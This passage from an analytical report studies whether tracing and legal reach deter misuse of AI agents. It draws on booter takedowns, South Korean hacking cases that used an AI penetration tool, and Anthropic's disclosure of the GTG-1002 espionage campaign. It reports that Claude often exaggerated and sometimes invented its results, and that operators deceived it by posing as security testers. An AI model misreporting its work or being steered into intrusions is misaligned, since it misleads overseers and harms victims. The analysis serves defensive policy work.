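This is a strong response to a rise of less than five percentage points in the chance of being caught. The young Americans in Hjalmarsson's research expected a similar rise in their risk of jail for car theft, but there was no convincing evidence that it changed their behaviour. The Danes may have responded more strongly because they believed their risk had risen by much more than it had. Each had given a DNA sample, knew what it was for, and may have thought that the police would now solve any crime he committed. Anker and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticity would be different if offenders misjudge the odds. A less memorable form of tracing might therefore have a much smaller effect, even if it improved detection by the same amount.

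The effect also varied by type of crime and offender. In the first year, the chance of a conviction fell by 63 per cent for violence and by 34 per cent for property crime, although the fall for property crime was only marginally significant. Sexual offences, which were rare in the sample, did not appear to change. Reoffending fell by 71 per cent among men facing their first charge and by 30 per cent among men with earlier charges. The effect was especially strong among fathers.

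Deterrence may have helped some men into work, and a job is a further reason to avoid arrest. Over the four years after the charge, registered men aged 24 to 30 were employed for about four months longer than they otherwise would have been, and younger men spent more time in education.

### Police action against booters

Online attacks for hire are closer to the misuse of AI agents, because the offender uses software against a distant target. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, often for $10 to $20 a month. Typical customers include players who want to knock an opponent out of an online game and teenagers who want to disrupt a school exam. Many customers wrongly think the service is legal.

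In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed after police action. They counted attacks using decoy servers that look useful to booters and record each attack's target. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week, given the season and the long-term trend, then looked for periods when the count fell well below that. Most of these periods began at or soon after a police operation or a court case. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used similar models and four sets of attack data to study two later waves of website seizures.

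| Date | Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| December 2017 | A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| April 2018 | Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
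| October 2018 | A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software; other police action occurs around the same time | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| December 2018 | The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| December 2022 | Police seize 49 domains | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Police seize 13 domains | No significant fall | None | Vu and colleagues |

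The falls are large, but their causes are less certain than in the DNA studies. There was no control group, and Collier and colleagues found the falls first and matched them with events afterwards, so some of the matches could be coincidence. They concluded that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect. The seizures probably caused only part of the December 2022 fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

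A seizure also takes away the website, so even a customer who isn't worried about arrest has to find another seller. The closure of the HackForums section had the longest effect in the table, and it worked by removing the place where customers found and compared booters. Part of the fall after each seizure is therefore deterrence by denial, or just inconvenience, and these counts can't separate that part from the part caused by fear of punishment.

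A British advertising campaign is better evidence of what a warning does by itself, because the booters kept running. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts, shown only in Britain, that told people searching for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attackers and their victims are often in the same country, so Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British targets with attacks on American ones. Attacks on American targets grew faster than in the previous year, but attacks on British targets stopped growing while the adverts ran and began to rise again a few months after they ended.

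The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Police in other European countries tried the same method, with mixed short-term results, according to research that Vu and colleagues cite.

Collier and colleagues doubt that any of this was deterrence in the classical sense, in which people reassess their risks. They think booters attract customers partly because many people believe the attacks are harmless and effectively legal, and that the adverts put off newcomers by contradicting this belief. Such a message could work on a teenager who wants to win a game, but someone planning to kill thousands of people already knows that it is a serious crime.

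### Where the attacks went

The seizures of December 2022 were the largest action against booters yet. The FBI, the National Crime Agency and the Dutch police took about half of the working booters offline. US prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned people after they registered.

More than half of the seized services came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 services that the police seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days. Most of the revived sites had almost the same name as before but attracted 80 to 90 per cent less traffic. The number of attacks still recovered by about February 2023, which suggests that many former customers found another service or another way to attack.

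Customers had plenty of alternatives. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported on their own websites, survived both waves, and smaller ones opened to replace the seized sites. Many customers already knew of several services, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other.

The police changed how some people saw the risk. Five years earlier, HackForums users had mostly described British police as lacking the skill to catch anyone. After the seizures, a few posts expressed fear of arrest, and several booter operators appeared to leave the business. But members of such forums may no longer be the main customers for booters, so we can infer little from their fears about why the attacks returned.

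Collier and colleagues had seen displacement in 2018 too. When one booter failed, others often absorbed its customers, though the demand could overwhelm smaller ones. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three major booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Some sellers also appear to have changed their methods. From March 2019, booters reported a growing number of attacks, but the decoy servers did not record a similar increase. The researchers attribute the difference to a shift towards attacks from hijacked computers, which the decoys could not detect.

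Police action can even provoke attacks. In the weeks after the Webstresser takedown, which Dutch police led, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent. Collier and colleagues think the increase was revenge. They also cite research on Operation Onymous, a police crackdown on online drug markets that reduced the number of dealers for about two months but had no lasting effect on trade.

### Treaties and warning messages

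The Convention on Cybercrime commits its members to outlaw certain online offences and to help one another investigate them across borders. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang, 2017) tested whether the convention reduced denial-of-service attacks, using records of attacks on targets in 106 countries, taken on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

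Enforcing the convention reduced attacks on a country by at least 11.8 per cent, but countries that enforced it with a reservation about international cooperation saw no similar effect. Both groups had outlawed the attacks, so this is some of the best evidence that r, legal reach, matters separately from whether the attacks are illegal. Hui, Kim and Wang also found signs that attacks shifted to countries that did not enforce the convention. The fall in attacks on a country that joined could therefore overstate the fall worldwide.

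The results for Webstresser fit the same pattern, as attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe after the takedown, but the drop in Russia was not significant. Collier and colleagues consider this unsurprising given Russia's approach to extradition, but a difference between countries after a single event is weak evidence.

Warnings have had a limited effect on people who are already breaking into computers. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, a 2014 paper by David Maimon and colleagues, reports two experiments on computers set up for intruders to attack. Some of the computers displayed a warning once an intruder had got in. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions and the second 3,768.

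The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders limit what they do instead of giving it up. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker for computers with high bandwidth, which may have been more valuable to the intruders.

A warning banner may also fail to deter the operator of an AI agent, because the agent reads the warning and the operator may never see it. Shortening an intrusion does little good if the intruder needs only a few minutes to do catastrophic damage.

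### What carries over to operators of AI agents

The people in these studies resemble many who might misuse an AI agent for fraud, harassment or petty sabotage. They had ordinary lives to protect, and most were within reach of the police. The Danish men were especially easy to reach because the police had already charged them. People like these would probably respond to better tracing, at least if they knew about it.

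If much of the Danish result comes from offenders knowing that their DNA is on file, it also supports the view that identity checks deter better than canaries, because a customer who has shown a passport knows that he is on file too.

But DNA registration applied only to people with a charge or conviction, and someone planning a catastrophic attack may have neither. Typical booter customers also took fewer precautions than a careful attacker would. Only about 3 per cent of requests to the seized sites came through proxies that hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a well-known anonymity network. This made them easy to trace, and police action worked partly because they were casual offenders.

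*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), by Cambridge researchers, suggests that it would be a win if booters became niche services for more committed criminals. That aim is sensible when the harm comes from thousands of small attacks, but it does not help with catastrophic misuse, where the committed minority is the whole problem.

Catastrophic attacks are too rare for this research to be repeated on them. The decoy servers recorded tens of thousands of denial-of-service attacks in a typical week, so a drop of a third stood out. Suppose that people attempted one catastrophic attack a year on average, and that a new tracing system reduced attempts by 42 per cent, as registration reduced reconvictions in Denmark. Over ten years, one would expect about six attempts instead of ten. But even if the system did nothing, there would be a 13 per cent chance of seeing six or fewer. A decade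 of records therefore could not reliably distinguish even a reduction this large from chance, and the few arrests so far of hackers who used AI can't settle the question either.

Aircraft hijacking is a rare example of a grave crime that was once common enough to study in this way. Collier and colleagues cite research by Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, who found that hijackings between 1931 and 2003 fell significantly after the introduction of metal detectors and increased enforcement. However, metal detectors work by denial (making the crime harder to carry out) rather than by tracing offenders.

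## AI-assisted hacking in South Korea, 2025–2026: one group arrested, one suspect abroad

In October 2026, South Korean police were investigating two large hacking cases in which the attackers had used the same AI agent. They traced one attacker to a home in Seoul, while the evidence in the other case pointed to southern China. Because both attackers targeted South Korean victims that autumn with much the same software, the cases allow an unusually direct comparison of legal reach, r in the formula. The attackers stole data and did not try to kill anyone or shut anything down, but how investigators found them and what the authorities could do next are also relevant to catastrophic misuse.

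### The Seoul arrests

On 26 October 2026, the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency announced that it had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, private academies and businesses (The Korea Times, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026). The thefts allegedly ran from September 2025 to October 2026. The group threatened to publish the data and demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations. Police know of only one payment, of 300,000 won (about $230).

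The alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, started with a tool that scans websites for weaknesses, according to *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026) in ZDNet Korea. In late August 2026, he began to combine a coding agent with ARTEX, an open-source AI agent for penetration tests, the simulated attacks that companies commission to find holes in their own systems. He broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days, according to *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026). The other 30 or so break-ins had taken about a year, so his rate rose from two or three a month to about 40. Some of the rise may reflect easier targets, since he also became less selective.

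The investigation began in June, when one victim complained to the police. Similar complaints followed from around the country, and in August the police merged the cases. *AI로 개인정보 90곳 해킹…820만건 빼내고 "돈 안 주면 유출" 협박까지* (최, 2026) reports that the ringleader did the hacking and sent the threatening emails, while accomplices phoned and texted the victims to demand money. Police arrested five accomplices between July and September. In early October they caught a sixth, who had given orders over Telegram. They traced the ringleader through the victims' access logs, searched his home on 13 October and arrested him two days later. An AI program was running on his computer during the search.

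Arresting the group's callers does not seem to have deterred its alleged ringleader. The arrests began in July, but he attacked faster than ever from the end of August, and the break-ins stopped only on the day the police reached his home. He may not have known about the arrests, or he may have thought the callers could not lead anyone to him.

Extortion also gave the police leads that a more destructive attacker might not provide. To collect a ransom, an attacker has to contact the victim and arrange a payment, and this group needed six extra people to do that. An attacker trying to disable a power grid wouldn't need the phone calls or the accomplices.

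His chances of escape had looked good beforehand. South Korean police solved only 22.8 per cent of hacking cases between 2020 and 2025, according to 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026). Most of his victims also kept quiet. Only 15 of about 90 had reported a break-in by late October, and the police learnt the full extent of the thefts from seized data and his own statements. But even 15 reports gave the police many chances. If each had carried a separate 22.8 per cent chance of leading to him, the chance that at least one would do so was

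1 − 0.772¹⁵ ≈ 0.98

The true figure was probably lower, because an offender who covers his tracks well in one case tends to do so in others. Still, a habitual offender's risk of being caught accumulates over many crimes, which isn't true of someone planning a single attack.

Accounts of the ringleader's training conflict. The Seoul police presented the case as a sign that AI is lowering the barrier to cybercrime. 何 reports that the ringleader had studied arts and sport and told investigators that he learnt hacking from YouTube and blogs. Yet he worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out simulated attacks. The Korea Times calls him self-taught but also says that he picked up his skills in that job.

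Both versions may be partly true, since he could have taught himself enough to get hired. Either way, he had three years of professional experience before he used ARTEX. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can multiply a trained tester's output, but not that it can turn a beginner into one. The difference also affects tracing, because the police can search a small pool of trained people more easily than everyone who has watched a video.

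### The bank intrusions

From late September to early October 2026, someone broke into a series of South Korean financial companies. At least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local media, according to *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 people affected and Shinhan Bank about 25,000, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 customers and Hana Bank 89.

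The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), CrowdStrike's researchers linked all the attacks to one internet address. The server there ran ARTEX and had a publicly accessible folder containing a document with Chinese-language instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

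ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its user has to connect one. This attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and also ran Claude Code sessions with models from two other companies, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. The instructions mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, where other open folders held the histories of earlier sessions.

In one of those sessions, the user asked for help with a résumé that would present them as a security researcher and describe the results of the hacking. The user gave their age as 26, along with their education and a location in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike could therefore propose a probable suspect without the provider logs that the canary protocol depends on. People seeking help from AI agents tell them personal details that they would have no reason to enter into an ordinary scanning tool, and the agent's files may preserve what they typed.

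CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and was probably after money, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). It thought the personal details probably belonged to the attacker, but warned that they were not enough to establish who the attacker was. News reports soon expressed less uncertainty. Reuters wrote on 8 October that the suspect "may be" a 26-year-old in Guangdong, and a day later that CrowdStrike considered this "most likely".

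There were good reasons for doubt. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) points out that the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. People embellish résumés, and a careful attacker could plant a false one. South Korean police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks and thought most of them served to hide the attacker's real traces. On 8 October they were still considering whether the attacker was one person or an organised group.

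The chance of being traced, t, turned out to be high for both attackers, in that each left enough evidence to point to a particular person. The evidence was stronger in Seoul, where the police had the suspect's computer, his hacking tools and the accounts he had used for the threats. In the bank case, they had a profile that might be false. Moderate confidence in an identification is enough to start looking for someone but would not normally justify an arrest. Better evidence could close that gap, but the police would still have less legal reach over a suspect abroad.

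When asked about the case on 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the ministry was not familiar with it and that China opposes and combats hacking.

### How a traced suspect comes within reach

In Seoul, the police force that identified the suspect could also search his home and arrest him, so r was close to 1. If the bank attacker lives in Guangdong, South Korean police need the Chinese government's help to make an arrest, even if they become certain of the attacker's name.

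One way is extradition, in which one country formally surrenders a suspect to another for trial. It usually requires a treaty, and the act generally has to be a crime in both countries, as hacking is almost everywhere. Nationality is the greater obstacle, because many countries, including China, do not extradite their own citizens.

A country that refuses extradition can still prosecute the suspect. China may have its own reason to do so, since The Straits Times reports that CrowdStrike found the same online account name in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. Someone who robs local companies as well as foreigners has much less reason to hope that the local police will take no interest.

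Governments also exchange evidence through mutual legal assistance. South Korean prosecutors could, for example, ask Hong Kong authorities for the contents of the second server or ask China to question a witness. Such help would mostly raise t, by showing who the attacker was and proving it in court, but it would not bring the attacker to Seoul.

The third possibility is that the suspect travels. A Russian citizen now awaiting trial in California allegedly infected about 80,000 computers between June 2016 and November 2017 by sending malicious files to users of a freelance-work website. Russia does not extradite its citizens, but authorities in Cyprus arrested him there in May 2021. He did not arrive in the United States until August 2026, nearly nine years after the last alleged offence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian hacker faces up to 20 years in prison*.

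A delay that long probably weakens the threat, because people tend to give less weight to what may happen years from now. Suppose that a suspect has a chance h each year of travelling somewhere that will arrest and extradite him, and that he discounts future events at a rate of d a year. Adding up the discounted chance of arrest in every future year gives the value of r that matters when he decides whether to attack:

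r = h ÷ (h + d)

If h is 5 per cent and d is 10 per cent, r is 0.33. With t at 0.7, the attacker in the earlier example gave up once r passed about 0.32, so the distant prospect of arrest would only just deter him. If he discounts the future at 50 per cent a year, r falls to 0.09 and he attacks. He can also lower h by staying at home. That is a real loss for someone who likes foreign holidays, but it is unlikely to stop a person from attempting mass murder.

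Publicity can raise t and lower r at the same time. CrowdStrike published its clues in the same week that the South Korean police opened their investigation. Other attackers could learn from the report that an AI agent's session files may identify them. But the suspect could also learn that investigators were looking at Guangdong, and now has a reason not to travel. Secret charges have the opposite effects, because a suspect who doesn't know about them may travel, but other attackers don't learn of the danger. US prosecutors released the Russian suspect's indictment more than five years after a grand jury issued it, so for most of that time it could not have deterred anyone.

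### ARTEX after its exposure

ARTEX's developer put the tool on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). In a report on 7 October, CrowdStrike connected ARTEX with the bank intrusions. The next day, the developer announced that there would be no more public versions or support because people had misused the tool. The developer also condemned illegal use and denied any responsibility for it.

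Withdrawing the original did not remove the copies. 최 (2026), in *[단독] 원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장*, reports that by 21 October there were at least 50 copies and variants, including one in Korean. Somebody also began selling an edition. Another copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. An attacker who installed that copy could have become a victim, and conceivably much easier to identify.

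ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the open internet between the start of June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool. Not all of their owners were attackers, since researchers and professional testers use ARTEX too. The tool was so new that much of this growth would probably have happened anyway, and news of the bank intrusions may have attracted users.

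The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the bureau wrote that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used the tool since at least August against targets including banks, governments, defence companies, hospitals and energy firms. The FBI estimated that the South Korean campaign had exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Elsewhere, attackers had compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

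In some intrusions, it took under three hours to go from first targeting a system to gaining privileged access, which lets an intruder control much of it. The Seoul police took about four months from the first complaint to get to the ringleader, which is far too slow to interrupt an attack that fast.

On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to "at least October 2026" and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. The bureau announced no arrests or charges and did not say who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The notice describes traces that ARTEX can leave in a victim's records. Those traces can show that ARTEX was used, but they aren't enough to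 identify the attacker because thousands of people have the tool.

Attacks therefore continued after the Seoul arrests and after CrowdStrike had shown that an ARTEX user carelessly left a résumé behind. This is weak evidence that the prospect of tracing deters nobody, mainly because ARTEX's users differ so much. A former security tester extorting money from golf clubs in his own country has more reason to fear the local police than a thief in another country does. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that an espionage group also uses the tool. Many of these people may never have heard of the Seoul arrests, and some of the attacks that the FBI described in December took place before the police announced those arrests.

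It is also impossible to tell from the record how many attacks there would have been without the fear of arrest. Suppose 100 people were attacking with ARTEX in early October, and without that fear the number would have grown to 300 by December. If fear of arrest had deterred half of the 200 newcomers, there would still have been 200 attackers in December. The FBI would have seen the number double even though 100 people had been deterred.

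A better test would resemble the comparison between Britain and the United States during the advertising campaign against booters. Researchers would count attacks on South Korean companies before and after 26 October, separating attacks by people living in the country from attacks by people abroad. If only the domestic attacks fell, legal reach would be a likely explanation. But investigators seldom know where an attacker lives until they have solved the case, and South Korean investigators solve fewer than a quarter of such cases.

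## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and state programs

If the suspect in the South Korean bank case does live in China, the Chinese police could still arrest him. When a government ordered the attack, the victim's police cannot count on an arrest, because they would need help from the government that employs the attackers. Legal reach, r, is therefore close to zero while the attackers stay in that country.

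### A campaign run on Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and closing accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms only a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state.

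The human operators chose the targets and told Claude, falsely, that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. The agents then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At one stage, they worked for one to four hours with only two to ten minutes of human attention, mostly to approve the next step. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports an estimate by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people. People still had to build the software that coordinated the agents and check results that Claude often exaggerated and sometimes invented.

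Anthropic's report blames China without giving its evidence, but Klein later described some of that evidence to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

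Outsiders had little evidence to check. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same objection, since potential victims could not tell whether the campaign had reached them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but asked how much the AI had added. These are good reasons to treat the attribution as one company's judgement, though none points to a different culprit.

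Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd because a Chinese state group could have used a private model, and an American provider was likely to detect the campaign. Saade concluded that the hackers wanted Washington to see what they could do. If so, S in the formula, the attacker's loss if punished, was negative, as it is for someone who wants the credit. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the better tool and the hackers had only some accounts to lose.

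China's foreign ministry responded much as it did in the South Korean case. Its spokesman Lin Jian said on 14 November that he was not familiar with the report, objected to accusations made without evidence and said China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities but named no individuals, and no public charges or sanctions appear to have followed.

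The exposure of GTG-1002 also didn't keep other states away from Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic linked the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. However, Anthropic can't count the state hackers who read about GTG-1002 and decided to use something else.

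### Officials acting on orders

A criminal who gives up an attack loses only the proceeds. An intelligence officer who refuses to carry one out may lose a career, or worse. If D is the loss from refusing an order, the officer obeys when

q·B + D > C + t·r·S

Here B is the officer's personal gain from success, which may be no more than a good performance review. Suppose q·B is 5, D is 20, C is 1 and S is 200, and the victim is certain to identify the officer, so t is 1. A foreign court can then deter the officer only if r exceeds 0.12. An intelligence service can keep r below that by forbidding its staff to travel to countries that might arrest them.

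International law also protects some officials from prosecution. Serving presidents and foreign ministers are immune in other countries' courts, and accredited diplomats are immune in the country that hosts them. Lawyers disagree about how far immunity covers ordinary officers who commit crimes on their government's behalf. The United States charges such officers anyway but has rarely been able to try one.

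One exception was Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security who tried to obtain American aviation secrets. Police in Belgium arrested him in April 2018 when he travelled there to meet a source, and Belgium extradited him to the United States that October. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, but his government got him back two years later in a prisoner exchange.

Contractors are more exposed to arrest than officers, because they are more likely to travel and their government may have less interest in getting them back. In July 2025, Italian police arrested a Chinese man at Milan's airport at the request of the US, which accused him of stealing COVID-19 research for Chinese intelligence. Four months earlier, US prosecutors had charged 12 Chinese nationals, most of them employees of a hacking contractor called i-Soon. Wang (2025) reports in *China rejects US hacking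 accusation, calls out hypocrisy* that China called those accusations groundless and told the US to stop abusing sanctions.

### Threats against the government itself

Because the officers are out of reach, the victim's government usually tries to punish the government that employs them. S then becomes the employing government's loss from embarrassment, reduced trade, ruined hacking tools or military retaliation, and r becomes the chance that the victim's government is able and willing to inflict that loss.

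The easiest response is to name the state responsible. Nye points out that evidence of responsibility has several audiences. The attacking government already knows what it did, and the victim's leaders can rely on secret intelligence, but the public and foreign allies need evidence they can see. A government that publishes its best evidence may also reveal how it got that evidence, and the next attacker will avoid the same mistake.

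Mistakes in an accusation can also do damage. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the web domains of two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, which it said Chinese state hackers had used against critical infrastructure. The group behind the platforms, QTFY, sells hacking services to the Chinese government and others, according to *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026). The announcement first said that the hackers had claimed victims across the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Two days later, the department changed this to say that they were targets and that the hackers had breached only some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). The correction did not affect the claim about who was responsible, but it made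 it easy for China to cast doubt on the rest.

The seizure also took away tools, which raises C, the cost of preparing the next attack. AI agents may make this kind of response less effective. In the past, exposing a tool might have forced a team of programmers to spend weeks replacing it. The Russian operator in Anthropic's 2026 report had agents that checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer could.

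The best evidence that threats can change a state's behaviour comes from the dispute over commercial theft. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies. None has stood trial. In September 2015, while the United States was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to benefit its own businesses. The agreement did not cover spying for national security.

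The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The timing fits an effect from the indictments, but it also fits China's reorganisation of its army and its anti-corruption campaign, which would have made it riskier for military hackers to steal on the side. By late 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and that December prosecutors charged two men with a long campaign of theft in association with the Ministry of State Security.

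The improvement therefore lasted a few years at most, and threats probably deserve only part of the credit. Still, the threat of sanctions suited its purpose, because China's leaders cared about access to the American market and could keep it by giving up one kind of theft while continuing to spy in other ways. That bargain became harder to maintain in 2018, when the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over a much wider set of complaints, because a threat deters only if the other side expects to avoid the punishment by complying.

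Sanctions have had less visible effect on Russian intelligence. In April 2021, the United States publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers had reached government departments through a software update. It imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. The same service later broke into the email of Microsoft executives, and the operation on Claude came after that, if Anthropic's attribution is right.

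### The Americans who hosted North Korean workers' laptops

North Korea earns money by placing computer specialists in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Many of the workers live in China. An American employer expects its new hire to be in the United States, so someone there has to receive the company laptop and keep it running at home for the worker to control from abroad. US officials call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

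On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced coordinated actions against North Korean remote work schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies. According to Otto (2026), prosecutors charged two American citizens, ten people in China and two unnamed defendants. They allege that the workers collected about $3 million in pay between 2019 and 2025. Police arrested the two Americans. One allegedly hosted laptops at home and received about $190,000 from five employers, and the other allegedly supplied a name and a fraudulent driving licence.

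In September, investigators had also searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that the department did not respond when asked whether the searches and the indictment were connected.

For the two Americans, as for the alleged ringleader in Seoul, r was close to 1. Better tracing might well deter people in their position, who earn a modest income from the scheme and could lose their home and their family's reputation. If it deterred enough of them, North Korea would lose access to jobs that its workers can't get from China.

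That hasn't happened yet. US prosecutors have brought several such cases since 2024, and the FBI says the scheme has adapted. The workers now pay Americans to appear in interviews and take drug tests, and look for recruits with money problems. Some hire freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the work itself. Otto also cites CrowdStrike's assessment that closing a laptop farm is likely to have only a limited effect, mainly in the area where it operated.

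A government that wants to run agents on an American company's models may need similar help, such as someone to open an account and pass an identity check. Of everyone in a state operation, these people are the most likely to be deterred by tracing. But the state doesn't need them if it can steal access, as did criminals described by Anthropic, who used a victim's stolen credentials for AI services for about three weeks.

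### How sure a government can be

An accusation of a state rests on probabilities. Suppose that either of two states, A or B, could have carried out an attack, and that investigators have a kind of clue that points to the right state 80 per cent of the time. The clue points to A. If the two states attack equally often, the chance that A is guilty is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose that B attacks four times as often as A. Before anyone looks at the clue, the chance that A is responsible is only 0.2. The same calculation gives

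(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The clue is as reliable as before, but when it points to A, the odds that A is responsible are now even. Out of 100 attacks, A carries out 20, and the clue correctly points to A in 16 of them. B carries out the other 80, and the clue wrongly points to A in 16 of those.

A second clue of the same quality would bring the chance of A's guilt back up to 80 per cent if it were independent of the first, but clues often aren't independent. GTG-1002 kept office hours, took weekends off and observed a Chinese holiday. These facts all suggest a team on a Chinese working schedule, so they count for less than three separate pieces of evidence. They also fit a private Chinese company about as well as a government office.

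State B may also plant the clue. If it can make 60 per cent of its attacks point to A, the chance that A is guilty falls to 25 per cent. US authorities say Russian military intelligence tried something similar at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, using North Korean internet addresses to disguise an attack on the opening ceremony.

For decades, investigators took an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). Anthropic now considers this sign unreliable because it has found criminals and a lone political activist using AI to run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

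Suppose, for example, that states are behind one in five intrusions, and that their intrusions are ten times as likely to be sophisticated as other people's. A sophisticated intrusion then has a 71 per cent chance of being a state's work. If AI reduces the difference from tenfold to twofold, the chance falls to 33 per cent.

### A model of deterrence with several suspects

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use this kind of reasoning to model how attackers and a defender respond to one another. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. He knows how much he would gain, and attacks if that gain exceeds the harm he expects from the retaliation his attack would bring. The defender sees either nothing unusual or a signal that points, with some probability, to one or more of the potential attackers. She then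 decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty attacker. Retaliating against an innocent one costs her 1, which leaves her with y − 1. If β is the chance that a suspect is guilty, she retaliates when

β > 1 − y

With y at 0.25, for example, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure. When there are no false alarms, β for attacker i comes from the same rule as in the two-state example:

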